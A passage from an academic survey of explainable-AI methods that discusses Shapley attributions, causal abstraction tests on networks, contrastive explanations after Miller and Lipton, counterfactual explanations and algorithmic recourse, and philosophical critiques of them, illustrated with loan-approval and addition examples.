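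A method that includes the world's causes can also always add causes before their effects. Where jobs lead to savings, this variant would give the job the whole 1/2 and savings nothing, although savings are the only feature that the model uses. Heskes and colleagues think that whether this variant is better may depend on the context, since people sometimes blame an outcome mainly on its root cause.

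Much of this dispute disappears once the question is clear. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses employment should set the inputs, and will find that it doesn't. An applicant who wants to know whether getting a job would lead to approval needs the method of Heskes and colleagues and a correct causal graph, which may be hard to obtain. The applicant's question is close to that of recourse, the actions a person can take to reverse a decision. *Null importance* (2026) similarly argues that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on which version of v a researcher chooses.

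Even the method of Heskes and colleagues explains only the model's prediction, not whether having a job makes people more likely to repay. *FADO* (2026) likewise concludes that the usual Shapley methods attribute a model's predictions and do not causally explain the process that produced the data. Methods for explaining that process need a causal graph or strong assumptions, even when researchers have access to the model.

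### How a network adds three numbers

Researchers can intervene on a network's internals much more freely than on a borrower. In causal abstraction, they intervene on the network to test whether it implements a specified algorithm.

Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, x, y and z. It might add x and y first and then add z, or it might add y and z first and then add x. The two algorithms always give the same output, so comparing inputs and outputs can't show which one the network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Both algorithms are behaviourally faithful to the network because they produce its outputs. To be "explanatorily faithful", an algorithm must also match the network's intermediate steps.

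The test requires an alignment, which pairs each variable in the algorithm with part of the network and translates between their values. The translation for the inputs and the output follows from how people use the network. Researchers must find the translation for intermediate variables, such as x + y, and check it by experiment, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) explains.

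Suppose a researcher suspects that one part of the network holds x + y. As in the loan example, they copy the activity of that part from one run, on (4, 6, 9), into another, on (1, 2, 3). Without the swap the output would be 6. With it, the output depends on what that part holds:

| What the swapped part holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| y + z | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| x only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
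| The whole sum | 19 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |

An output of 13 supports the researcher's hypothesis. One match could be a coincidence, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and usually report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. The algorithm fully abstracts the network only if every swap matches. Geiger and colleagues describe the two in that case as having the same counterfactual behaviour.

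This method keeps more of its philosophical source than most of the borrowings described so far. The swap is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and it lets researchers answer the kind of question that Woodward thinks an explanation should answer. The method is also useful because reading a network's weights may reveal very little. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to compare two pairs of objects, and could not tell from its weights whether it used the algorithm they had in mind.

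A successful test supports a causal claim about the network. Suppose the three numbers are a borrower's debts and the network uses their sum to predict default. The test could show that the sum determines the prediction, but not that reducing the debts would make the borrower less likely to default.

### When the mapping does the work

Networks often spread a variable over many units, so researchers usually translate a layer's activity into new coordinates before swapping it. The addition example already shows a problem with this translation.

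Suppose a network has one unit each for x, y and z, and an output unit that adds all three at once. No single unit holds x + y, but the layer can also be described by the quantities x + y, x − y and z. To swap x + y from the input (4, 6, 9) into the input (1, 2, 3), we set the sum to 10 and keep the difference at −1. This puts 4.5 in the first unit and 5.5 in the second, so the output is 4.5 + 5.5 + 3 = 13, as the first algorithm predicts. If we describe the layer by y + z, y − z and x instead, swapping y + z in the same way gives 16, as the second algorithm predicts. The network passes both tests for every pair of inputs, although it computes neither x + y nor y + z as a first step.

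*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) takes this problem much further by proving that a suitable map between a network and an algorithm always exists if nothing restricts the map. Roughly, a flexible enough map can be built to give each pattern of activity whatever label the algorithm requires, and to use patterns that lead to the right outputs. Almost any network then fits any algorithm, so we learn almost nothing about the network from a successful test.

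The paper also compares three kinds of map in experiments. Identity maps use the units as they are, linear maps rotate the layer's coordinates, and non-linear maps pass the activity through another reversible neural network, which can be made larger. More complex maps revealed more algorithms, even in networks that could not solve the task. This is therefore a practical problem for researchers who learn their maps from data.

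One reply is to allow only linear maps, on the assumption that networks represent concepts linearly. This rules out the most extreme cases, but the assumption needs independent support, because a network that represented a concept non-linearly could fail the test even if it used the algorithm being tested. The restriction also doesn't settle the addition example, where the maps are already linear. One could respond that a network adding three numbers at once has no preferred order, so both algorithms are acceptable descriptions of it. That seems reasonable for addition, but it gives up the claim that the test identifies the one algorithm the network uses.

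Researchers could also penalize an explanation for the complexity of its map, much as LIME balances accuracy against complexity, but they would then need to decide how much complexity is too much. A useful check is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. If the algorithm fits that network equally well, its fit to the trained network is poor evidence that training produced the algorithm.

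Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic, holding that each network contains a single ideal explanation of its behaviour for researchers to find. Their definition requires an algorithm's intermediate values to "closely match" the network's activity at each layer. To apply it, researchers still have to decide how much translation to allow before comparing the two.

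## Miller's survey and the spread of contrastive explanation, 2017 to 2026

In 2017, Miller and two colleagues complained that XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. They took their title from Alan Cooper's *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, which blames confusing software on programmers who design it for people like themselves. XAI researchers know their models better than anyone else does, which makes them poor judges of what would help a loan applicant. They can know exactly what caused a model's output and still explain it badly to the person who asked. Apart from the small scan of papers described earlier, Miller and his colleagues based their complaint on their own reading of the field.

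In "Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum" (2017), Miller, Howe and Sonenberg wanted XAI researchers to read the philosophers and psychologists who study explanation, and to test explanations on people. They still praised the paper that introduced LIME, which drew on none of this literature, because Ribeiro and colleagues had run their own experiments with people. They did not ask for such experiments in every paper.

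### Four findings from over 250 publications

Miller examined over 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and discussed the most current and relevant of them. He highlighted four findings that he thought most AI researchers did not know.

Miller finds that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened (the "fact") rather than another (the "foil"). He took these terms from Lipton and much of the psychology from Hilton. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door shut. It is a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too. Miller states the finding more strongly than some of his sources do. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, for example, think people sometimes ask a plain question, with no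 foil, out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world.

Explanations are also selected, because people expect one or two causes rather than the whole causal history. Lewis noticed this but did not say how people choose the causes, so the evidence comes from psychologists. When people imagine how an outcome could have been different, they tend to undo events that were abnormal, close to the outcome or within someone's control.

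Miller's third finding, headed "Probabilities probably don't matter", is that citing a cause works better than citing a statistic. The heading overstates this, since he adds that truth and likelihood do matter. "We refuse 90% of people with your savings" explains less to an applicant than "your savings left your score below our threshold". A statistic satisfies people only if they also learn what causes the pattern. Salmon required much the same of scientific explanations, but he was describing what explanations should do, while the research by Hilton and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo that Miller and colleagues cite is about how people judge them.

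Finally, explanations are social. They are part of a conversation, so they depend on what the explainer thinks the other person believes. Lewis had described explaining as giving someone information about a causal history. Hilton added that explanations follow the rules of conversation, and the psychologist Bertram Malle described how people explain each other's behaviour through beliefs, desires and intentions.

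Drawing on this research, Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to win someone's trust or get them to act in some positive way. Lewis would have rejected this conclusion. A bank could use it to defend a comforting but false explanation, which Hempel's requirement that explanations be true would rule out.

Miller concentrated on everyday explanations of why a particular thing happened, and only partly covered scientific explanations of general relationships. He reasoned that users lose trust when they cannot follow a particular decision, not when they lack a general theory of the system. This focus suits the loan applicant but is less useful to an auditor who wants to know how the bank's model treats savings in general, or a researcher who wants to know which algorithm a network uses.

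The choice also let Miller set Hempel aside in a few lines, arguing that experiments had found many problems with the deductive account as a theory of everyday explanation. He left out the stronger objections, such as the flagpole and salt examples.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review that DARPA funded for its XAI programme, gives philosophy even less space. Its account of what makes a good explanation draws mainly on psychology, the history of AI and experiments with users. The history of explanation in AI fills 27 pages, and one co-author, William Clancey, had worked on MYCIN's explanations. The philosophy of science takes up about a page. The review lists four views, which treat explanation as deduction, as reasoning about mechanisms, as statistical inference or as relative to a purpose, and then refers readers to Wikipedia, the Stanford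 Encyclopedia of Philosophy and two longer surveys, one of them Miller's.

Mueller and colleagues also report a consensus that explanations relate events to theories. Lewis would have disagreed, since on his view someone who mentions a bald tyre partly explains a crash without using any theory.

### Pertinent negatives

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, developed a contrastive method for neural networks, using the terms "pertinent positive" and "pertinent negative" from medicine and criminology. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, probably has flu rather than pneumonia. The cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives because their presence supports the diagnosis, while sputum and chills are pertinent negatives because their absence supports it.

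To find the pertinent negatives of an image x, the algorithm searches for a small addition δ that would change the network's classification. It minimizes

c × f(δ) + β × Σ|δᵢ| + Σδᵢ² + γ × (reconstruction error of x + δ)

where f(δ) = max(score of the original class − highest score of any other class, −κ)

The constants c, β and γ weight the terms. The first term falls as another class overtakes the original one, and stops falling once that class leads by κ. The next two terms keep the addition small and limit it to a few pixels. The last term uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild typical images, to penalize additions that make the image unrealistic. A similar search finds the pertinent positives, a few of the existing pixels that would get the same classification on a blank background.

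For one handwritten 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have turned the 3 into a 5. Dhurandhar and colleagues set out to answer the plain question of why the network put the image in its class, and their search selects whichever other class is easiest to reach. The result looks like an answer to "Why a 3 rather than a 5?", although no one had asked about a 5. It would not tell someone who had expected an 8 why the network did not classify the image as an 8.

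Pertinent positives do not meet Lipton's Difference Condition, because they can also be present in the contrast case. In the medical example, a patient with pneumonia can also have a cough, a cold and a fever. Pertinent positives are also weaker than an abductive explanation (AXp), because they preserve the classification only when all other features are blank, while an AXp preserves it whatever values those features take.

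### "Rather than" questions and "but" questions

By 2021, researchers were answering "why not?" questions about classifiers, planning systems and agents that learn from rewards. In *Contrastive Explanation* (2021), which shares its main title with Lipton's essay, Miller argued that few of these researchers used the difference between fact and foil. Many gave one full explanation of the fact and another of the foil, leaving people to find the difference themselves.

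Miller extended Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause to cover two types of question, which he calls counterfactual and bi-factual. A counterfactual question, "Why P rather than Q?", is about a single situation in which Q did not happen. A bi-factual question, "Why P but Q?", is about two actual situations, such as two loan applications, or one application before and after the bank updates its model. In an earlier study, some clinicians had wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but different diagnoses. Miller knew of no XAI work that answered such requests.

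The answer to a "rather than" question is a pair of settings of the same variables, X = x and X = y. Slightly simplified, the pair must meet these conditions:

- CC1: X = x is at least part of an actual cause of the fact.
- CC2: The foil did not happen.
- CC3: X = y would be at least part of a cause of the foil in some possible variation of the situation.
- CC4: The two settings have no values in common.
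- CC5: No larger set of variables meets the other conditions.

CC4 is Miller's version of the Difference Condition. His main example is an imaginary program that classifies insects and spiders by five features. Someone asks why it labelled an image "bee" rather than "fly".

| Label | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

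All five features are causes of the label "bee", because changing any one of them would have altered the output. CC4 removes the legs, eyes and compound eyes, which are the same for a fly. That leaves two pairs: a stinger rather than no stinger, and four wings rather than two.

This answer is sensible, but the matching definition for "but" questions is too broad. The refused applicant earns 75,000 and has 25,000 saved, while the approved applicant earns 60,000 and has 40,000 saved. The savings explain the different decisions, but Miller's definition also counts the refused applicant's higher income as part of the explanation. That income is a cause of the refusal, since the bank would have approved the loan with an income of 100,000. The approved applicant's income is a cause of the approval, since the bank would have refused the loan with an income of 20,000, and the two incomes differ.

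Lipton had left open which events correspond to each other, and Miller's definition treats any two different values as a difference. A test from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, which Miller also describes, handles this case better. The test is whether the bank would also have refused the approved applicant if that applicant had had the refused applicant's figure. With savings of 25,000, the approved applicant would have scored 185,000 and been refused, but with an income of 75,000 the score would have been 275,000 and the bank would still have approved. Miller proves that his contrastive causes have a similar property when they are all changed together, but a single cause can still fail Hesslow's test.

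### A strict case: Alice and Bob

Description logics are formal languages for stating facts and general rules so that a program can derive what follows from them. Two recent papers in this field use Lipton's account to answer "but" questions about two people.

Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Tell the Difference?*, imagine a hiring process in which candidates get an interview if they have a journal article and either have funding or lead a research group. Alice has all three, while Bob has only a conference paper. Explaining the two cases separately might attribute Alice's interview to her article and group, but show that Bob would have needed an article and funding. These explanations are hard to compare because one involves a group and the other involves funding. Koopmann and colleagues instead fit a single pattern to both people and divide it into what they share and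 what only Alice has. Both have published, but only Alice has a journal article and only she has funding.

*Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows that a literal translation of Lipton's condition can fail to remove facts that both cases share. In its example, a company hires qualified AI experts, and anyone who publishes on an AI topic counts as an expert. Alice and Bob are both qualified, but Alice publishes on machine learning and Bob on mathematics. The literal version compares the statements that prove the company hired Alice with the missing statements that would prove it hired Bob, and deletes any that appear in both sets. But the first set contains only statements in the knowledge base and the second contains only statements outside it, so the sets never overlap. The explanation therefore still mentions that Alice is qualified, although Bob is too.

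Mahmood and colleagues also require the explanation to separate what is true of Bob from what is missing, and to ignore statements that differ only in the name, such as "Alice is qualified" and "Bob is qualified". The remaining explanation is that Alice publishes on machine learning and Bob does not.

The translation of Lipton's condition was at fault, since the condition itself already refers to a corresponding event. Swapping names provides a precise test of correspondence, and Lipton had no such test. However, these explanations cite the premises of a proof, whereas Lipton asked for a cause. Given the right law about light, a program that explains in this way could cite two flagpoles' shadows to explain why one flagpole is taller, even though the shadows don't cause the difference in height.

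Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studies programs that choose actions based on stored beliefs, desires and intentions, much as people do on Malle's account. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. When asked why it fetched the card, it gives six reasons, including that it wanted kitchen coffee and that a colleague with a coffee machine was out. When asked why it did not borrow a colleague's card instead, it gives only two reasons, that it had its own card and that it preferred using that one. The algorithm leaves out the goals and conditions that both actions share.

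The table compares these methods with what Lipton required.

| Work | Who chooses the foil? | Does the answer leave out what fact and foil share? | Does it cite causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhurandhar and colleagues | The algorithm | Only the pertinent negatives do | Yes |
| *Contrastive Explanation* | The person asking | Yes, if the values are identical | Yes |
| Koopmann and colleagues | The person asking | No, but it lists this separately | No, it cites premises |
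| Mahmood and colleagues | The person asking | Yes | No, it cites premises |
| Winikoff | The person asking, or all valid foils if they name none | Yes | Yes, the agent's own reasons |

Miller's model and Winikoff's algorithm come closest to implementing the condition. Methods that give two full explanations take only the question from Lipton.

### Tests with people

Winikoff also ran an online survey to test whether contrastive explanations help people. It drew 161 responses, and 104 remained after Winikoff excluded people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Each participant saw six scenarios, three with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none.

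Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Both differences were statistically significant. But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation.

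Contrastive explanations did not score higher for quality or for having the right level of detail. People who read them felt they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios. Six separate tests have roughly a one-in-four chance of producing at least one such result by luck.

All the participants also compared the two kinds of explanation directly. They preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in another two, and had no clear preference in the rest. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation used tossing the pancake as the foil, so it didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suspects that many people had never considered tossing it, and advises letting users name their own foil. This fits van Fraassen's account of why-questions.

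The systems in this study were trustworthy, so trusting them was reasonable. But more trust is not always a benefit, and the results do not show whether contrastive explanations would help people notice a mistake.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, measured skill in an experiment with 628 people. Their system predicts what a person would probably choose and explains how the AI's choice differs. The predicted choice gives the system a foil that the person is likely to have in mind. The contrastive explanations improved people's ability to make decisions on their own more than one-sided explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. This is stronger evidence that contrasts help people understand, because it does not rely on their opinion of the explanation.

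Such experiments seem to be rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 XAI papers in the bibliographic database Scopus. They narrowed these to 253 by searching the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment". They then read the 253 papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested a method on people.

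The true share is probably higher than 0.7%, because the search terms did not include "user study", a common name for such a test, and would have missed any test described only that way. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. But they also cite a review by Meike Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five evaluated their methods with users. The two samples differ, so one in five may be too high for the whole field, but the gap is too large to treat 0.7% as a good estimate.

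The 128 papers with tests did not always provide good evidence. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some just asked participants whether they found the method explainable. Knowing about the 2017 complaint also seems to have made little difference. Eleven of the 253 papers cited it, and six of those had tested their methods on people, about the same proportion as among the rest.

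## Counterfactual explanations of decisions, 2017 to 2026

Someone who is refused a loan usually has an obvious foil in mind, which is getting the loan. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the application that would have led to that outcome. Wachter and colleagues proposed such explanations in 2017, shortly before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. Their proposal had a legal purpose and also drew on philosophy.

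### A gap in the law

Lawyers were then debating whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues thought it gives no legally binding right. The regulation uses the word "explanation" only once, in an introductory passage without legal force. Its binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Wachter and colleagues took to mean a general overview of the system rather than the reasons for one decision. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) report a stronger official interpretation, that the GDPR requires at least explanations of specific decisions.

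Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to explain every automated decision, whether or not the law required it. They thought an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time. A counterfactual can do this without revealing how the model works, so the company keeps its trade secrets and people don't need to understand the model.

### Measuring the smallest change

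Let f be the model, x the applicant's data and y′ the output that the applicant wanted. The method searches for altered data x′ that minimize

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the model's output is far from the target, and the second measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The model stays fixed while the search repeats with larger and larger values of λ until the output is close enough to the target.

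For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD is the median distance between people's values and the median value, so a change counts as small if people often differ by that much. Adding up absolute changes also tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

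The refused applicant could have got the loan by raising income by a third, from 75,000 to 100,000, or savings by a fifth, from 25,000 to 30,000. Which change is nearest depends on the measure:

| Distance measure | Nearest approved application |
|---|---|
| Divide by the MAD, which is 30,000 for income and 5,000 for savings | Income up by 25,000 |
| Divide by the MAD, which is 10,000 for income and 5,000 for savings | Savings up by 5,000 |
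| Add up the squared changes in dollars | Income up by about 962 and savings by about 4,808 |

The first two rows differ only in how much other people's incomes vary. The third row spreads the change over both features, which makes the explanation awkward.

Wachter and colleagues saw similar effects when they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They asked what changes to these inputs would have given each of five students an average prediction. With squared distance, one counterfactual required an earlier grade average of 8.4 and another −1.6. With the MAD distance, the earlier grades stayed the same and the exam scores changed. For both Black students, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's output depended on race. The same network's counterfactuals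 for the three white students left race unchanged, so a counterfactual that doesn't change race is no evidence that a model's output is independent of it.

Researchers were already using almost the same search to find adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. The altered images often look no different to a person but do not resemble anything a camera would produce. Wachter and colleagues concluded that a counterfactual must come from a world that is possible as well as close.

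### What the method keeps from Lewis

The method keeps Lewis's idea of the closest possible world but drops the link between counterfactuals and causes in the world. Wachter and colleagues adapted their definition from the theory of knowledge, where some philosophers require a belief to be "sensitive", meaning that if p were false, a person S would not believe p. They changed the condition to "If q were false, S would not believe p". When this holds, q explains S's belief in p.

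Someone might trust a person because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust, although it does not make anyone trustworthy. Similarly, low savings can explain why a model refused a loan even if savings have no effect on whether people repay. The explanation still makes a causal claim about the model, because changing the savings entry would change the output. In Pearl's terms, that change is an intervention on the model's inputs.

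The method also works in the opposite direction from Lewis's truth condition, which starts with a supposition, such as a higher income, and determines what would have followed. Wachter and colleagues start with the approval and look for a supposition that leads to it. They hold all the other features constant, whereas in Lewis's closest worlds a higher income would have its usual consequences, such as higher savings.

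### From counterfactuals to interventions

Karimi and colleagues built their case for a different method on those consequences. In their version of the loan example, people looking for a home save 30% of their salary:

savings := 0.3 × income + U

For this applicant, U = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500. If the applicant's income rises to 85,000, savings rise to 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000. The score is then 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, and the bank approves the loan. A raise of 10,000 is therefore enough, rather than the 25,000 given in the counterfactual explanation. With a raise of 25,000, the applicant would have savings of 32,500 and a score of 262,500, well above the 225,000 that is enough for approval.

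Advice can also fail if it ignores the consequences of an action. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who learn that their rice would yield more at a higher altitude. If they move the paddy uphill, the temperature falls, and the yield may not improve.

Karimi and colleagues therefore look for the set of interventions that leads to approval with the least effort, once all their effects have followed. They prove that with a correct causal model, this never takes more effort than acting on the nearest counterfactual. In a test on German credit data, the nearest counterfactual for one 32-year-old man amounted to waiting six years. Their method recommended waiting one year and borrowing 800 dollars less, which they counted as 42% less effort. For 50 refused people, acting on the nearest counterfactual took 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another. These figures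 depend on a causal graph that Karimi and colleagues assumed, with equations they fitted to the data, and on their own measure of effort.

They suggest that existing counterfactual explanations should be called "contrastive" because they leave out the causal structure of the world. Wachter and colleagues had already argued for leaving it out, because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public, and because counterfactuals can be used to find mistakes in the data. If a clerk typed 25,000 instead of 30,000 for savings, correcting the entry does not change income, so it is right to treat the two features separately.

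This reply works for understanding and contesting a decision, because both depend on how the model treats its inputs. It does not cover the third purpose, getting a better decision next time, because the applicant has to act in a world where income affects savings.

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) accordingly requires answers to two questions, why the bank refused the loan and what the applicant can do to get it. *From Explanation to Recommendation* (2022) goes further and treats recourse as recommendation rather than explanation. The loan example supports this separation, because "Earn 85,000" is good advice but a poor explanation of the refusal. Someone with that income and 25,000 saved would score only 210,000.

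### A philosophical basis for recourse

In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) use counterfactuals to explain what recourse is and why people need it. They borrow the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a "modally robust" good, which provides a benefit across a range of ways things could have gone. For example, a friend favours you now and would still favour you if you fell on hard times.

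On this view, people have recourse if they can reliably reverse harmful decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies, including future ones, so getting one refusal reversed is not enough. They must also know that they can do this.

One argument for recourse is that people need it to plan their lives. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. A refusal then upsets the whole plan, and people who expect no way around such setbacks have little reason to plan far ahead. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a New Jersey study in which 42% of people with a suspended driving licence reported losing their job, and 45% of those could not find another. For readers who reject Pettit's focus on consequences, they add the Kantian argument that human dignity rests on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life, which recourse protects.

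Their definition has practical results. They separate recourse in the narrow sense, where the applicant changes something, from an appeal, where the bank corrects a mistake in its data. They want a refusal letter to offer both. They also point out that a list of recommended changes can let people down in several ways:

- The model may change while the applicant is still working on the list.
- Two changes may each be possible but not together, such as studying full-time and paying off debts.
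- The applicant may be too ill to act, so family and friends need to be able to act instead.
- The change may be too much to ask, like risky eye surgery for a would-be pilot, and people who decline it may blame themselves.

They don't want programmers alone to decide which changes are realistic. An undocumented immigrant, for example, may be unable to open a savings account. They propose panels of experts and affected people to help decide.

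The argument is a good one for recourse, but it supports counterfactual explanations only indirectly. A competent appeals office could give people much of the same security without computing a closest world. The argument also doesn't require every refusal to be reversible, since some would-be pilots cannot see well enough to fly.

Other papers start from different ethical theories. *From Explanation to Recommendation* uses the capability approach, which judges arrangements by what people are able to do and be. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) draws on the idea that luck in one's starting circumstances should not decide who gets desirable positions. The paper notes that a fair model can still offer unfair recourse, for instance if one group has to work much harder than another to reverse a refusal.

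### Hidden assumptions

Barocas and colleagues question whether counterfactual explanations give people usable advice, even when they describe the model correctly. Their first objection is that changing a feature is not itself an action, and one action can change several features. Suppose a lender considers income and time in the current job. An applicant who needs a higher income can move to a better-paid job, but this resets their time in the job to zero and may lead to another refusal. Waiting for a raise increases both figures, so a smaller raise than the explanation recommends may be enough.

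Their second objection is that the distance measure doesn't reflect how hard it is for the applicant to work another year or get a raise, which varies from person to person. One lender's data may make an extra year in a job equivalent to 5,000 dollars of income, while another's may make it equivalent to 10,000. In the loan example, the first two rows of the distance table give the same applicant different advice only because of how other people's incomes vary.

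People also have goals that the lender doesn't know about. Someone may want a new job for its health insurance, even though keeping their current job would help their loan application. An applicant told only about income and debt cannot know that changing jobs would hurt the application.

Good advice can also go out of date when lenders retrain their models. Wachter and colleagues suggested treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep, which would solve this problem if the law enforced it. A model may also favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five, so an applicant advised to stay longer in a job could stay too long. Finally, lenders also set interest rates. A lender could explain how to qualify for its most profitable rate, and the applicant might never learn that a cheaper loan was possible.

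Better advice would require more information about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox, because the lender would have to invade applicants' privacy to respect their autonomy. Giving applicants many counterfactuals to choose from avoids invading their privacy, but enough counterfactuals would reveal the model that the lender wanted to keep secret.

Some of the objections do not apply to every kind of explanation. US credit law already requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. One official method is to find the factor on which the applicant falls furthest below the average applicant. If the average applicant earns 90,000 and has 20,000 saved, the principal reason for refusing the loan in the example is income, although savings need the smaller percentage increase. Barocas and colleagues think the principal reason may be the better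 explanation when someone wants to know what counted against them. A counterfactual that picks the easiest change could hide that a decision depended mostly on something nobody can change, such as race.

*Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) cites both the critique by Barocas and colleagues and the one by Venkatasubramanian and Alfano.

### If Nora had not been Latina

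Some counterfactual explanations mention race, like those for the two Black law students. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, doubt that such statements make sense. Their example is "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan." To judge it, we have to imagine a Nora who differs only in race, which requires a view of what race is.

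Kasirzadeh and Smart consider three views of race. On the biological view, race consists of inherited traits, and we can imagine changing those traits and nothing else about Nora. They reject this view as scientifically outdated. Racial sceptics think that races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. Social constructivists think that history and power created racial categories, and that the concept of race is worth keeping to fight injustice. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that a category of this kind arguably cannot vary separately from that purpose. The counterfactual therefore seems to depend on the biological view, which they reject.

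The step about constructivism is the weakest, and they hedge it. A more direct version of the worry is that race, as constructivists understand it, affects where people live, which schools they attend and what they earn, so a realistic Nora of another race would differ in other ways too.

Matt Kusner and colleagues, who had proposed a counterfactual test of fairness, thought that experimenters could change how others perceive a person's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people also disagree about what that perception is. A narrower reply for XAI is that a bank can change the race entry in Nora's file and run the model again without settling what race is. If the output changes, the model uses the entry. This test does not show what would have happened to Nora had she not been Latina, and it can miss discrimination that works through her postcode. The objection therefore applies more to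 the wording of the explanation than to the test.

Kasirzadeh and Smart also object that similarity between worlds is vague, and that different ways of ranking worlds can make the same counterfactual true or false. They do not want to ban counterfactuals, but they list questions for designers to answer before using them, such as whom they consulted about race and what they lose by treating it as a variable.

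### An experiment with aliens

Engineers have tried to avoid unrealistic counterfactuals by accepting only plausible ones, such as those that match a real case in the training data. These are usually further from the original input. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested whether the closest counterfactuals or the plausible ones help people more.

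Kuhl and colleagues ran an online game in which participants fed a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, participants chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack grew or shrank. A hidden rule made one plant nutritious only in certain combinations with two others. After every second round, participants saw which choices would have given better results. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, and the other saw plausible ones from the training data. Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible ones to work better.

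They recruited 100 people and excluded 26 for answering too fast, failing attention checks or giving repetitive answers, leaving 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. The closest group did better as the game went on (p = .017 for the interaction between group and round), and its packs were significantly larger in the last two rounds. The difference between the groups averaged over all rounds was not significant (p = .112).

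The advantage did not extend to saying which plants mattered in the rule. The closest group got 2.85 out of five right on average and the plausible group 3.21, which is not a significant difference. The groups also took about the same time to decide and found the explanations equally useful.

Kuhl and colleagues explain the result with Lewis's idea that the relevant worlds are those most like our own. People may find a counterfactual more plausible when it differs less from what they did. They also mention simpler explanations that fit the data too: small changes are easier to take in, and a near miss can motivate people to try harder. Lewis's theory concerns which counterfactuals are true, so an experiment on learning cannot confirm it. The participants knew nothing about alien diets, so they could not tell a realistic meal from an unrealistic one. Loan applicants know a lot about incomes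 and savings, so plausibility may matter more to them.

### All the closest worlds

In *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) state in logic the previously informal comparison between Lewis's worlds and a model's inputs. They treat every possible combination of feature values as a world and replace Lewis's similarity with the distance between combinations. They prove that, under suitable conditions, a counterfactual about the model is true exactly when a matching minimal change to the input produces the new output. They admit that their simplest version assumes that features are independent and include everything causally relevant, which is usually false.

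Asher and colleagues also show how a true counterfactual can mislead. A bank tells a woman who earns 50,000 euros that she would have got the loan if she had earned 100,000. This is true, but she would also have got it on her actual income if she had been a man. They do not count an explanation as fair unless it exposes such a bias.

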